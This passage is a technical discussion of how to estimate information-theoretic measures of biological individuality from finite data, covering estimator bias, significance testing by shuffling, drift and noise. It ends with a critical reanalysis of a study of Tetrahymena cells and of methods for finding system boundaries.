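For two unrelated ten-state variables and 500 samples, this bias is 81/693, or about 0.12 bits. The samples average five for each of the 100 combinations of states, but by chance some combinations occur eight times and others twice. This unevenness raises the estimated association above zero even though the variables are unrelated.

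### Why A and nC suffer more than A\*

Since A is an average over the states of the environment, a ten-state environment leaves about 50 samples instead of 500 for each estimate, which then has ten times the error. The excess becomes

|E| (|S| − 1)(|S′| − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits,

which is 1.17 bits in the example. The same happens to nC, with the system's states dividing up the samples.

The table gives the average scores a researcher would estimate if the system and its environment were both ten-sided dice rolled every second. The true scores are all zero.

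| Samples | A\* | A | nC | NTIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.12 | 1.17 | 1.17 | −1.05 |
| 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.12 | −0.11 |
| 50,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

The first row has the same pattern as the push-button lamp, with low A\* but high A and nC. Too little data can therefore make two unconnected dice look like a colony held together by its interaction with its surroundings.

Adding history makes this worse. Conditioning on two environmental states instead of one divides the 500 samples among 100 combinations, and the formula gives an excess of 11.7 bits. A ten-state system cannot score more than 3.3 bits, so the approximation is no longer valid. The actual excess is about 1.6 bits, half the possible range.

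### Correcting the counts

The Miller–Madow correction subtracts the expected excess from the estimate. It works well when each combination of states has several samples. In Bâ's motor insurance example, a driver's age class gives 0.014 bits of information about claim severity. An estimate from 100 policies is too high by about 0.043 bits, three times the true value, and the correction removes nearly all of this excess.

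A corrected score still needs a significance test, because estimates also vary by chance around their average. For the two unrelated ten-state variables, about 5% of 500-sample records give an uncorrected A\* above 0.15 bits, so an uncorrected estimate of 0.13 bits is not evidence of persistence.

The Miller–Madow correction fails when the record contains almost as many different states as samples. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) shows this in small neural networks that sort data into classes. It estimates the mutual information between the pattern of active units and the class, and groups the results by the number of distinct patterns per sample. With fewer than 0.05 patterns per sample, the correction averaged 0.11 bits, less than the variation between training runs. With more than 0.3, it averaged 3.7 bits and made the average estimate negative, which is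 impossible for mutual information.

Researchers can at least recognize a negative score as a sign of error. Three more refined corrections produced no such sign. Above 0.9 patterns per sample, they changed the estimate by less than 0.07 bits and left it close to its maximum. These methods correct each entropy separately, and the corrections almost cancel when nearly every sample has its own pattern. Agreement between runs did not indicate accuracy either, since the uncorrected estimates varied least where they were most wrong.

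Individuality scores run into this problem once a system has many parts. Suppose the system is ten coins that someone tosses afresh every second, so its true A\* is zero. The coins have 1,024 joint states, and in 500 seconds most of the states that occur appear only once. Each of those states then seems to determine the next one, and counting gives an A\* of about 8 bits out of a possible 10. Collecting a fixed number of samples per state does not solve this. *Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* (2015) cites a proof that, in that case, the worst-case error of both the plain and the corrected entropy estimates does not shrink to zero as the system and the sample grow together.

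A simple check is to repeat the estimate on parts of the data. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, recommend splitting the record into two, three and up to ten equal parts, plotting the average estimate against the number of parts, and extending the line back to zero parts, which corresponds to an infinitely long record. If the points do not lie on a straight line, the researcher should report that the estimate has failed. For the unrelated ten-state variables, the average is 0.12 bits with all the data and about 0.23 with half, so the line extends back to close to the correct value of zero. For the ten coins, the average instead falls from 8.1 bits with all the data to 7.5 with half, because the estimate mostly reflects the length of the record.

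### Nearest neighbours and neural networks

Counting requires a finite set of states, so researchers have to divide measurements such as concentrations or positions into bins. Nearest-neighbour estimators do not need bins. For each data point, they find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in both variables together, then count the points within that distance in each variable alone. The counts are high if the variables are unrelated, because the distance is large, and low if they are closely related, because points that are near in one variable are also near in the other.

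Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, found that these estimators needed little computation and were hard to outperform for a few variables. They were impractical on raw images, where calculating the distances took too long. The amount of data needed also grows quickly with the number of variables. An argument in Abdelaleem and colleagues implies that if the finest relevant detail is a tenth of a variable's range, the sample must be much larger than 10 to the power of the number of variables. For A, that means far more than a thousand samples if S, S′ and E are single quantities, and far more than a billion if each consists of three.

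The estimator also fails when values repeat. In five of the networks in *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets*, between 23% and 78% of the test samples had exactly the same internal state. Their nearest neighbours were at distance zero, and the estimator gave zero or nearly zero information where counting gave 0.2 to 0.9 bits. Biological data could easily have the same problem, since an instrument may report zero for every concentration below its detection limit.

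Neural estimators train a network to distinguish real pairs of measurements from pairs matched at random. The better the network does this, the more information the variables share. Abdelaleem and colleagues came close to the correct value of 4 bits with only 256 samples of two 500-dimensional variables. But the relation between those variables depended on just ten hidden quantities. When it depended on 100 or 500, the estimates were far too low even with about 100,000 samples. Neural methods are promising for a cell or a colony whose many measurements reflect a few underlying processes, but researchers can't assume that an unfamiliar system is like this.

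These networks can also memorise their training data. Abdelaleem and colleagues therefore report the training estimate from the point in training when the estimate on separate test data peaks. Estimates from InfoNCE, a popular method, also cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of pairs it compares at once, which is 7 bits for 128 pairs. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) presents a variant that tracked true values from 2 to 10 bits with batches of only 64.

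Even so, Foresti and colleagues found "no universal winner" among the estimators. Those built on diffusion models, which learn to reconstruct data from noise, avoided the ceiling but needed many samples and tended to overestimate with too few. Their estimates also depended on how each variable was distributed. One recovered about 100 of 128 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits) for normally distributed variables, but only 50 for uniformly distributed variables with the same dependence. Compressing the data first often helped more than changing the estimator.

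Individuality scores are harder to estimate because most of these methods estimate plain mutual information. A researcher can compute A as I(S′;S,E) − I(S′;E), but the two estimates have different errors, so their difference can be far off or negative. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) sets small negative estimates to zero. This avoids impossible values but raises the average estimate when the true value is zero.

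### What no sample can guarantee

Some of these limits apply to every method. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider procedures that take N samples and return a guaranteed minimum for the mutual information, correct at least 99% of the time whatever the distribution. They prove that with 50 or more samples such a procedure will almost never return more than

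2 ln N + 5 nats.

With 500 samples this is 25 bits. To certify 100 bits, a researcher would need about 90 trillion samples.

The proof rests on a look-alike distribution:

1. Mutual information between discrete variables cannot exceed the entropy of either one, so a guaranteed minimum for the information is also a guaranteed minimum for the entropy.
2. Take the true distribution and keep its most likely outcomes, a number of them proportional to N². Replace all the rarer outcomes with an equal number of new ones that share the leftover probability evenly.
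3. The look-alike has a limited number of outcomes, so its entropy is at most about 2 ln N plus a constant.
4. The rare outcomes are so unlikely that a sample of size N will probably not contain any of them twice. Without such a repeat, nothing in the pattern of repeats reveals which distribution produced the sample.
5. The guarantee must hold for the look-alike too, so the procedure has to return a value small enough for both.

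The ten coins also show that a record in which no state recurs could come from a system with a million possible states or with vastly more.

McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the published guarantee that MINE, a well-known neural estimator, is accurate with a moderate number of samples. Their theorem rules out only guarantees that hold without assumptions, so good estimates are still possible. They suggest estimating the two entropies separately and subtracting one from the other. This often works for large values, but the result is not guaranteed to be a minimum or a maximum for the true value.

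Assuming a known number of states helps, though perhaps less than one would hope. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives a worst-case formula under this assumption. With two ten-state variables and 500 samples, its 95% interval covers every possible value of the mutual information. Narrowing the interval to half a bit on either side of the estimate takes about 180,000 samples.

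Another option is to use outside knowledge. Because utterances almost never recur, Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, use a language model's predictions instead of counts. They withhold one speaker's words from the model, and the drop in its accuracy measures how much information those words carry about what the other speaker will say next. They also estimate the information that two premises of an argument share about its conclusion. The estimate was 0.63 bits per token (a word or part of one) for real arguments and 0.12 for premises and conclusions matched at random. Since it is above zero even for random matches, it needs to be compared with a baseline.

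### Shuffled records and memory

Shuffling provides a baseline for almost any estimator. The researcher randomly reorders one variable's values, which destroys its relation to the others, and recalculates the score. After many repetitions, the share of shuffled scores above the real one indicates how easily chance could have produced a score that high.

A plain shuffle is appropriate for A\*, because the question is whether the system has any memory at all. For A, the shuffle should exchange the system's states only between moments when the environment was in the same state. Otherwise it also destroys the relation between system and environment.

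A plain shuffle is misleading when it removes memory that the comparison should keep. Suppose two coins are in different cities, and each second someone turns each coin over with probability one in ten. Each coin usually stays the same for several seconds, so the two often match, or fail to match, for long stretches by chance. Shuffling breaks up these stretches, which makes the real record look exceptional.

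Cliff, Novelli and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence*, express the problem as an effective sample size. For two unrelated series, the variance of their measured correlation is approximately

(1/T) (1 + 2 Σ r<sub>x</sub>(u) r<sub>y</sub>(u)),

where T is the length of the record and r<sub>x</sub>(u) and r<sub>y</sub>(u) are the correlations of each series with itself u steps later. For the coins, both are 0.8 to the power u, and the factor in brackets is about 4.6. So 500 seconds provide only as much evidence as 110 independent pairs. A shuffle test meant to give false positives 5% of the time gives them about 36% of the time, and I(S′;E) wrongly suggests that one coin carries information about the other.

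In simulations by Cliff and colleagues, standard tests reached false-positive rates of 100%. On brain scans, tests with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% had actual rates above 80% for mutual information and above 65% for Granger causality, a linear relative of transfer entropy. Transfer entropy, or nC, is partly protected from these errors because it accounts for the system's present state. That is enough for the coins, but not for a system whose memory extends beyond its present measured state.

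The usual remedy is to cut one series into blocks and shuffle them, keeping the order within each block. *Cross Mutual Information* (2025) describes this test for mutual information, and the software library *infomeasure-rs* (2026) advises matching the block length to how long the series' values depend on earlier ones. Another option is to generate artificial series with the same correlations over time as the original, but *Surrogate time series* warns that small inaccuracies in those correlations can produce false positives.

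### Systems that change during the record

Drift creates apparent information that more data will not remove. Suppose someone tosses a coin that lands heads 10% of the time, then halfway through the record switches to one that lands heads 90% of the time. Each toss is independent of the last, but A\* over the whole record is 0.32 bits because the present face indicates which coin is in use. If the environment is a second, unconnected pair of coins switched at the same time, nC is 0.09 bits.

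Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how badly this can mislead. They trained simulated agents to play a social dilemma and a coordination game. The agents began by trying actions at random and gradually settled into a strategy. Papadopoulos and Psannis then tested for transfer entropy between agents from separate runs, which could not have influenced each other. The table gives the false-positive rates for tests with a nominal rate of 5%.

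| Test | Social dilemma | Coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| Plain shuffle | 100% | 99.95% |
| Shifting one whole series in time | 100% | 98.2% |
| Plain shuffle without the early training period | 3.05% | 11.8% |
| Shuffle within blocks of time | 5.25% | 5.5% |

Shuffling within blocks works because it compares early moments only with early moments and late ones only with late ones. In the social dilemma, it found 82.5% of the links deliberately inserted at one strength, but its false-positive rate rose to 9.8% when the game had four learning agents.

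This is the reverse of the remedy for memory, which moves the blocks and preserves the order inside them. A growing embryo or an ageing colony has both memory and drift, so neither shuffle is right for it. If the researcher has many records that start under the same conditions, a better baseline pairs the system from one record with the environment from another at the same age. This keeps the memory and the drift of both. Repeated records also allow a separate estimate at each age. They are easy to produce by simulation, and Rajpal and colleagues averaged over 10,000 runs for each mutation rate.

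### Unmeasured surroundings and noisy instruments

The conclusion can be wrong even when all of these tests succeed, if the researcher has left out part of the environment. The coin that copies its neighbour has an A of 0 and an nC of 0.47 bits. If the researcher records an irrelevant variable as the environment instead of the neighbour, A becomes 0.53 bits and nC becomes 0, so the coin looks like a self-sufficient individual. Shuffling won't remove this result, because the association between the coin's successive states is real.

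An unmeasured influence can also create a false nC. If the weather affects the measured environment today and the system tomorrow, the environment will help predict the system without affecting it.

One can look for missing variables by testing whether earlier states improve a prediction made from the present ones. In the basic model, they should not. But this test would not reveal the copying coin's missing neighbour, because the coin's own record looks exactly like that of a coin that someone occasionally turns over.

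Measurement noise usually lowers the scores. If an instrument misreads the occasionally turned coin 5% of the time, A\* falls from 0.53 to 0.33 bits. But noise can raise nC. Suppose the turned coin is the system and its delayed copy is the environment, so that the true nC is zero. If the instrument misreads only the system, the copy helps to reveal which readings were wrong, and nC rises to 0.03 bits. With a long enough record, this increase would be highly statistically significant, although the copy has no influence on the coin.

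### When the true score is infinite

If a quantity varies continuously and its present value exactly determines its next one, A\* is infinite. For example, the position and speed of a frictionless pendulum predict their next values to any number of decimal places, and each place adds information. An estimate from finite data then depends mainly on the bin width, as *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* notes for deterministic neural networks. If A is also infinite, NTIC is undefined.

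Noise makes the score finite but also makes it depend on the instrument's precision. For a normally distributed quantity that differs between histories but never changes within one, A\* is 6.1 bits if the error of each reading is 1% of the quantity's spread, and 9.5 bits if it is 0.1%. If a cell and a colony were measured with different precision, the difference between their scores would partly reflect the instruments. The researcher should fix a common resolution before comparing them, ideally the smallest difference that matters to the systems under study.

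### How each failure shows in the results

| Problem | Sign in the results | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Too few samples | Scores fall as the record grows; A and nC are far above A\* | Estimate from parts of the data and extrapolate |
| Nearly every state is unique | Scores rise with the length of the record and hardly vary between runs | Use fewer or cruder variables |
| Miller–Madow correction outside its range | Negative scores | Report a failed estimate, not zero |
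| Many identical readings | Nearest-neighbour scores near zero where counting gives more | Count the ties and use another estimator |
| Ceiling of a neural estimator | Scores level off near the logarithm of the batch size | Enlarge the batch or change the method |
| Shuffle that destroys memory | Significance disappears when the shuffle moves whole blocks | Match the blocks to the length of the memory |
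| Drift | Systems from separate runs seem to influence each other | Shuffle within periods or pair separate records by age |
| Unmeasured environment | Often none; sometimes earlier states improve the prediction | Measure more variables or intervene |
| Measurement noise | Scores change with the precision of the instrument | Measure the error with repeated simultaneous readings |
| Infinite information | Scores keep rising as the bins narrow | Fix and report a resolution |

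## A full measurement on living cells

In *Community First Theory*, Takashi Ikegami, Hiroki Kojima and Akiko Kashiwagi apply most of the steps described so far to *Tetrahymena thermophila*, a swimming cell about a twentieth of a millimetre long that reproduces by splitting in two. They choose variables, estimate A\*, A and NTIC, and compare the results with shuffled records. They conclude that community comes before individuality, and that a cell acquires its own identity only through its relations with other cells. The paper gives enough numbers to check how much of this follows from the measurements.

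### From one cell to eight

Each recording begins with a single cell in a round chamber 0.8 mm wide and about 0.015 mm deep, which is shallow enough to keep the cell in focus. Over up to 14 hours, this founder divides into two, four and then eight genetically identical cells. Counting all four generations, each chamber yields 15 cells, and the seven chambers yield 105. The seven founders have no siblings, which leaves 98 cells to score.

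The measurement has five steps:

1. A camera takes a frame every 100 milliseconds, and tracking software follows each cell.
2. The system's state is the logarithm of the cell's kinetic energy, which the team takes as half the square of its speed.
3. The environment's state is the average kinetic energy of the other cells in the chamber at the same moment.
4. A nearest-neighbour estimator with k = 8 gives A\* and A, and the difference between them is NTIC. The team does this separately for the early, middle and last phases of each cell's life.
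5. The team shuffles the sibling average 50 times for each cell in each phase and repeats the estimate. A score counts as significant if it exceeds 95% of that cell's shuffled scores.

Mean NTIC in the middle phase changed little with k, staying between 0.029 and 0.035 bits for values from 3 to 12. The choice of variables probably matters more. The analysis represents each cell only by its swimming speed, leaving out its position, the chamber wall and the state of the shared liquid.

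### Three classes of cell

The team sorts the cells with two tests. A cell is independent if its kinetic energy has no significant relation to the sibling average. Otherwise, it is coupled if its NTIC is significantly above zero, and "information-closed" if its NTIC does not differ significantly from zero.

| Phase of the cell's life | Coupled | Information-closed | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
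| Early | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| Middle | 38% | 27% | 28% |
| Last | 75% | 13% | 10% |

The middle row excludes eight cells. Seven had inconsistent results on the two tests, which the team attributes to noise. The other had a significantly negative NTIC, which the team treats as a false positive.

In the team's interpretation, newborn cells belong to the collective. About a quarter of them then reach "situated autonomy", in which a cell determines its own future while staying in contact with its siblings. Most cells are coupled again before they divide.

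### How much the siblings matter

In the middle phase, a cell's own state gave 0.94 bits of information about its next state on average, while its siblings' average gave 0.05 bits. The cell's own state was the better predictor for all 98 cells.

The other scores follow from these. NTIC is the information the siblings provide about the next state, minus nC, so a mean NTIC of 0.03 bits leaves about 0.02 bits for nC. Subtracting NTIC from A\* leaves about 0.91 bits for A. Once a cell's swimming speed is known, adding information about its siblings therefore improves the prediction by only about 2%.

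Part of this imbalance comes from the time step, because a swimming cell cannot change its speed much in a tenth of a second. When the team averaged kinetic energy over blocks of ten frames, mean NTIC in the middle phase rose to 0.12 bits. The siblings must provide at least that much information about the next block on average, since NTIC can never exceed the information they provide.

The small scores also make the classification of cells as coupled or closed less reliable. The significance threshold for NTIC ranged from 0.022 to 0.048 bits, depending on the cell. The mean score of 0.03 bits lies inside that range, so the cutoff between the two classes falls in the middle of the data. Two cells with the same NTIC could be classed differently because one swam more erratically, and a cell whose score is not significant may still have a nonzero NTIC.

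The team reports that NTIC in the middle phase stays close to zero at every block size, and concludes that closure does not depend on the time resolution. But the mean quadrupled between single frames and blocks of ten, reaching 0.12 bits, which is well above every limit used for single frames. Those limits would widen with fewer data points, so the share of closed cells at one-second resolution is unknown.

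### Is a cell with NTIC near zero closed?

In the classical definition, a system is closed when nC is zero, and the closure is non-trivial if NTIC is also positive. *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness* (Chang, Biehl and colleagues, 2020) follows this definition. Ikegami, Kojima and Kashiwagi cite that paper for NTIC, but they call a cell closed when NTIC is near zero.

Their reason is that nC can be zero because a cell is isolated, and they are looking for cells that are in contact with others but still autonomous. When NTIC is zero, A equals A\*, so a cell's state predicts its future equally well whether or not one knows what its siblings are doing. They consider such a cell self-sufficient, even if its siblings add some information of their own.

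As they say, nC = 0 does not distinguish an isolated system from an embedded one, but the classical distinction between trivial and non-trivial closure already does. They are wrong to equate nC = 0 with causal isolation, as the street lamp with a light sensor shows. Chang and colleagues give a similar case, in which a system that merely copies a fully predictable sensor is closed although its environment drives it.

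Their argument against the classical condition also contains a slip. They write that nC = 0 covers independent cells, coupled cells and cells that are closed by their definition, but then note that the last group violates the condition. It must, because when nC = 0, NTIC equals the information the siblings provide about the next state, so NTIC can be zero only if the siblings provide none.

Two lamps from earlier examples show how much the definitions differ. Suppose a panel contains a street lamp and a push-button lamp, and its environment is the sky and the button. The street lamp contributes an NTIC of 1 bit and the push-button lamp contributes −1, so the panel's NTIC is 0, although its state is clearly related to the sky. The panel is closed by the new criterion. Yet nobody can predict the push-button lamp without watching the button, and the panel's nC is 1 bit. The street lamp alone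 is predictable without outside information, and it would count as coupled.

The property the team measures is real and could be worth reporting. It means that shared and synergistic information balance, which is different from outside information being irrelevant. The team also argues that a closed cell must have synergistic information under any rule for separating the parts. That is true under the rule the team adopts, minimum mutual information. But under the unique-information rule, NTIC can also be zero because shared and synergistic information are both zero, as in the panel with a steady lamp and a signal lamp.

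### Two readings of a positive score

*Community First Theory* also gives two conflicting interpretations of positive NTIC. In the introduction, a positive value means that the cell's own past predicts its future beyond what the community can explain, and identifies "self-sustaining individuals". In the conclusion, a high value means that the collective alone largely predicts the cell's future and that "the community determines the individual".

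The main result reverses depending on which reading is correct. Under the first, the 97% of newborn cells with a positive NTIC start as individuals and later lose some of that status. Under the second, they start under the group's control, and only this reading fits the claim that community comes first.

Neither reading matches the formula. A measures the information a cell's state gives about its next state beyond what the community's state gives, and it is high in the middle phase whatever the value of NTIC. I(S′;E) measures the information the community's state gives about the cell's next state. It averages 0.05 bits in that phase, so the community cannot determine much of what the cell does next. A positive NTIC means that the cell and its siblings provide largely the same information about the cell's next state, and it does not indicate which of them controls that state.

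### Cells that keep the same timetable

Newborn cells overlapped heavily with their siblings, with a mean NTIC of 0.51 bits in the early phase against 0.03 in the middle phase. Interaction is one possible explanation. Another is that the cells divide at about the same time and, the team reports, swim slowly just after one division and just before the next, so sisters would speed up and slow down together even without interacting.

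Suppose two cells in different chambers both swim slowly for the first half of the early phase and fast for the second half, and an observer records only "slow" or "fast". Each cell's speed then reveals the other's, so NTIC is about 1 bit even though the cells never interact. Averaging over longer blocks smooths out brief fluctuations and leaves slow trends, and it raised early NTIC from 0.51 bits for single frames to 0.91 for blocks of ten. This rise fits the explanation but is only a hint, because slow interactions between the cells could also produce it.

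The team excludes the early and last phases from its study of inheritance because the changes in speed would confound it. Those changes also affect the share of coupled cells in each of these phases, and therefore affect the pattern the theory relies on, in which cells couple, close and couple again.

The shuffles do not remove the problem. According to its appendix, *Community First Theory* keeps the cell's own record intact and randomly shuffles the values of the sibling average, which destroys both their slow trend and their short-term memory.

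Memory alone could produce many false positives. If the logarithm of kinetic energy followed a normal distribution, 0.94 bits would correspond to a correlation of about 0.85 between one frame and the next. If the sibling average were equally persistent, and both correlations faded at a constant rate, a linear test with plain shuffling would find a significant relation in about 44% of unrelated pairs instead of 5%. The study's nearest-neighbour estimator behaves differently, so 44% is not the study's error rate. Longer recordings would not fix the problem, since Cliff and colleagues found that the standard tests remain invalid at any sample size unless they are corrected for memory.

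False positives would affect the closed class most. An unrelated cell counts as closed if it passes the first test by accident and then shows no significant NTIC. A weakly coupled cell also counts as closed if its NTIC is too small to detect. Some of the 26 closed cells in the middle phase may therefore be misclassified independent or coupled cells.

For the middle phase, where speeds are fairly steady, Yuan and Shou (2024), in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, offer a better test, which slides one record along the other and so keeps the order within each:

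1. Cut r frames from each end of the cell's record.
2. Slide the sibling record by every whole number of frames from −r to r, and calculate the score at each position.
3. Count the positions, including the original one, at which the score is at least as high as in the original position. Call this number B.
4. Reject independence at the 5% level if B/(r + 1) is at most 0.05.

They prove that false positives stay within the chosen limit as long as the shifted record is stationary, meaning its probabilities do not change over time. At the 5% level, r must be at least 19. In practice it must be much larger, because a shift of two seconds hardly changes a slowly varying record.

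The early and last phases need a comparison between chambers, which pairs each cell with the sibling average from another chamber at the same age. *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* calls such comparisons relatively easy with, for example, twenty or more independent trials that do not differ systematically. Seven chambers are too few to judge each cell separately, but they would allow a pooled test, since seven sibling records can be assigned to seven chambers in 5,040 ways. However, the team did not film all the chambers in the same way.

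### Do closed cells resemble their parents less?

The team also compared how daughters and parents moved. For each cell, they took the distribution of kinetic energy over the central 25 minutes of the cell's life. They then measured the distance between the parent's and daughter's distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they overlap less.

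| Class of the daughter | Cells | Divergence from parent (mean ± spread) |
|---|---|---|
| Coupled | 37 | 0.173 ± 0.073 |
| Independent | 27 | 0.221 ± 0.132 |
| Information-closed | 26 | 0.276 ± 0.161 |

The overall test for a difference between the three classes gave p = 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, though the team calls it significant. The direct comparison of closed and coupled cells gave p = 0.041 after correction for multiple comparisons. In a random pairing of a closed cell with a coupled cell, the closed one has diverged further from its parent about 68% of the time.

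The data do not establish that the effect is specific to closed cells. The team argues that it is, because independent cells do not differ significantly from coupled ones, but closed cells do not differ significantly from independent ones either.

These tests treat the 90 cells as independent, although sisters share a parent and up to eight cells share a chamber. Comparing class averages within each chamber avoids this problem. Closed cells diverged more in six of the seven chambers, and in the seventh the averages were almost equal, at 0.153 and 0.154. A signed-rank test on the seven differences gives p = 0.03, which is stronger support than the overall test provides.

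However, the largest difference, 0.486 against 0.141, depends on three closed cells in one chamber, and without that chamber p rises to 0.06. The team had stained the cells in that chamber and one other with ink to make them easier to track. Those two chambers also had by far the largest divergence between founders and their daughters, at about 0.59 and 0.47. The team suggests that these founders moved distinctively. It saw no obvious effect of the ink on swimming, but a founder that has just spent two hours in ink may move differently from its descendants.

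Generation could also affect the comparison of classes, which does not control for it. Mean divergence fell from 0.313 in the first division to 0.227 in the second and 0.197 in the third, so if closed cells were more common among the first daughters, they would diverge more for that reason alone. The "sibling average" also changed across these divisions, from the speed of a single sister to an average over seven cells, which may alter the chance of detecting a relation.

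Even if the difference is real, it is awkward for the theory. The coupled cells resembled their parents most, which suggests that coupling preserves a way of moving, but the team writes that coupling "actively generates, rather than suppresses, behavioral diversity". The team argues that the community produces a mixture of classes and that the closed cells supply the diversity. Across the seven chambers, those with more closed cells in the last generation tended to show more divergence, but the correlation of 0.58 has a p-value of 0.17.

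### Which came first?

The results indicate that a *Tetrahymena* cell's swimming speed is more closely related to its siblings' speed near a division than midway between divisions, and that the cells with the clearest relation may resemble their parents somewhat more. The paper presents this as initial evidence from one species and one kind of measurement.

The order of events is harder to establish. Every recording begins with a single cell, so in the plainest sense the individual came first. The team means that a new kind of identity arises within the group. But A\* and A, the scores that Krakauer and colleagues designed to detect individuals, both average above 0.9 bits in the middle phase, when only about a quarter of the cells count as closed. By those scores the cells are strong individuals anyway, and there is no evidence in the numbers that this depends on their siblings.

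Earlier studies cited by the team found rich differences in behaviour among *Tetrahymena* cells at low density, where the cells seldom interact. The team replies that crowded cells are in a different regime. One could test this by removing one sister right after a division and following the other alone in the same kind of chamber. If the solitary cell's movements were equally predictable from its own past, and it drifted equally far from its parent, neither result would require the community. Part of this comparison is already possible with the founders, because A\* can be calculated without siblings and each founder's score can be compared with those of its descendants.

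## Searching for where the individual ends

Each score so far is calculated for one division of the variables into system and environment, so finding an individual requires comparing many divisions. Krakauer and colleagues suggest starting with a small system, moving variables into it from the environment, and watching how the scores change. But their formulas show that the scores alone give no reason to stop before the system includes every variable.

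### Why the largest system always wins

Let X be the variable that moves into the system and R the rest of the environment. Krakauer and colleagues use the chain rule to derive the changes:

- A\* rises by I(X′;S|S′) + I(S′,X′;X|S)
- A rises by I(S′;X|R) + I(X′;S,X|R,S′)
- nC falls by I(S′;X|S) and rises by I(X′;R|S,X,S′)

None of these terms can be negative, so A\* and A never fall when the system grows. nC can rise or fall, because adding X makes its influence on the old system internal but also counts the outside influences on X. When the system includes every variable, no environment remains, so nC is zero and both A\* and A equal the total. The complete set of measurements therefore does at least as well as every smaller system on all three scores. Short records add to this bias toward larger systems, because they inflate estimates of A\* most for systems with many states.

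In 2014 Krakauer and colleagues proposed enlarging the system until a further addition no longer improves its prediction of its own future. They expected the growth to stop by itself, and thought that adding a second animal's limbs to the first would not improve the prediction. The limbs add nothing to a prediction of the first animal's future, so I(S′;X|S) is zero. But the enlarged system's future includes the limbs' future, which their present state predicts very well, so A\* rises. The 2020 paper accepts that the scores cannot locate precise boundaries and calls for a penalty on system size, but it doesn't specify the penalty or a search algorithm.

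### Two lamps with nothing in common

The two lamps in different cities, each keeping its own state, are the simplest example of the problem. If each is on or off with equal probability, one lamp has an A\* of 1 bit and the pair has 2 bits, although nothing connects them. The two lamps that swap states every second also have 2 bits as a pair, but neither lamp's current state predicts its own next state. A good method should treat the first pair as two individuals and the second as one. The table gives several candidate measures, all in bits except the ratio in the third row.

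| Measure | One steady lamp | Two unrelated steady lamps | One swapping lamp | Both swapping lamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A\* | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A\* minus 0.5 per variable | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| A\* divided by entropy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| nC | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A\* minus what the parts predict | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

### A cost on size

Suppose we subtract c bits from the score for each variable included. One steady lamp then scores 1 − c, and the unrelated pair scores 2 − 2c. If c is below 1, the pair scores higher, and if c is above 1, including any lamp lowers the score, so no value of c selects a single lamp. The A\* of unrelated variables adds up, so a fixed penalty per variable admits every variable that adds more than c bits, whether or not it belongs with the rest. Penalizing each bit of entropy instead has the same effect here.

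A penalty that grows faster than the number of variables can separate two unrelated lamps, but it also breaks up real systems. If the penalty for n variables is cn² bits, one steady lamp outscores the unrelated pair only when c exceeds 1/3. But three lamps in a ring, each of which adopts the state of the lamp before it, together score 3 − 9c, which is positive only when c is below 1/3. Smaller powers of n hardly help, since none that separates the two unrelated lamps gives a ring of four a positive score. A penalty based only on the number of variables cannot distinguish a large organism from a large collection of unrelated parts.

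### Dividing by size

Dividing A\* by the system's entropy, or by its number of variables, removes the advantage of larger systems. For the steady lamps, both methods give 1 for a single lamp and 1 for the pair, so neither ranks one above the other.

Dividing A\* by its maximum favours fragments when some parts persist more than others. A steady lamp grouped with the coin that someone occasionally turns over has an A\* of 1.53 bits out of 2, a ratio of 0.77, while the lamp alone has a ratio of 1. An animal's skeleton would likewise rank above the whole animal, because bones change less than muscles and nerves. The ratio therefore works better for comparing candidates chosen on other grounds than for finding them. Rajpal and colleagues use it for such comparisons when they report normalised scores for groups of species.

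The two divisors also treat copies differently. If two lamps always show the same state, the pair has an A\* of 1 bit and an entropy of 1 bit. Dividing by entropy gives 1, and adding more copies doesn't change the score. Dividing by the number of variables gives 0.5, so one lamp scores higher than the pair. In a tissue whose cells all carry the same information, dividing by entropy gives one cell and the whole tissue the same score, while dividing by the number of variables gives the single cell a higher score.

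### Stopping when nC no longer falls

Krakauer and colleagues also suggest a combined test, under which an addition belongs to the individual if it raises A\* and lowers nC. This works for the lamps in different cities, because one lamp already has an nC of zero. Adding the other cannot lower it, so the analyst stops at one. The test also works for the swapping lamps, where adding the second lamp lowers nC from 1 bit to 0.

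Adding lamps one at a time fails on the ring of three. A single lamp has an nC of 1 bit because it depends on the lamp before it. Adding that second lamp makes the influence internal, but the second lamp depends on the third, so nC stays at 1 bit. Only adding the third lamp brings nC to zero. A search that requires nC to fall at every step therefore stops at one lamp, while one that allows nC to stay level completes the ring but also adds the unrelated lamps.

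Sense organs cause a similar problem. Suppose an eye has two light-sensitive cells that each receive a fresh bit from the world every second, but the eye passes on the state of only one cell to the brain. The brain's nC is 1 bit without the eye and 2 bits with it, so the test excludes the eye.

The result also depends on the starting point. Given two separate pairs of swapping lamps, an analyst who starts with one lamp from each pair sees nC fall from 2 bits to 1 and then to 0, and ends up treating all four lamps as one individual.

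The 2014 preprint adds a test that requires no measurements of the environment. Krakauer and colleagues call a system sufficient if knowing its earlier states doesn't improve a prediction made from its present state, and they prove that every closed system is sufficient. A lamp from the swapping pair rightly fails this test, because its next state can be predicted perfectly from its state one second ago but not from its present state. However, a single steady lamp and the unrelated pair both pass, so the test can't distinguish between them.

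### Subtracting what the parts predict

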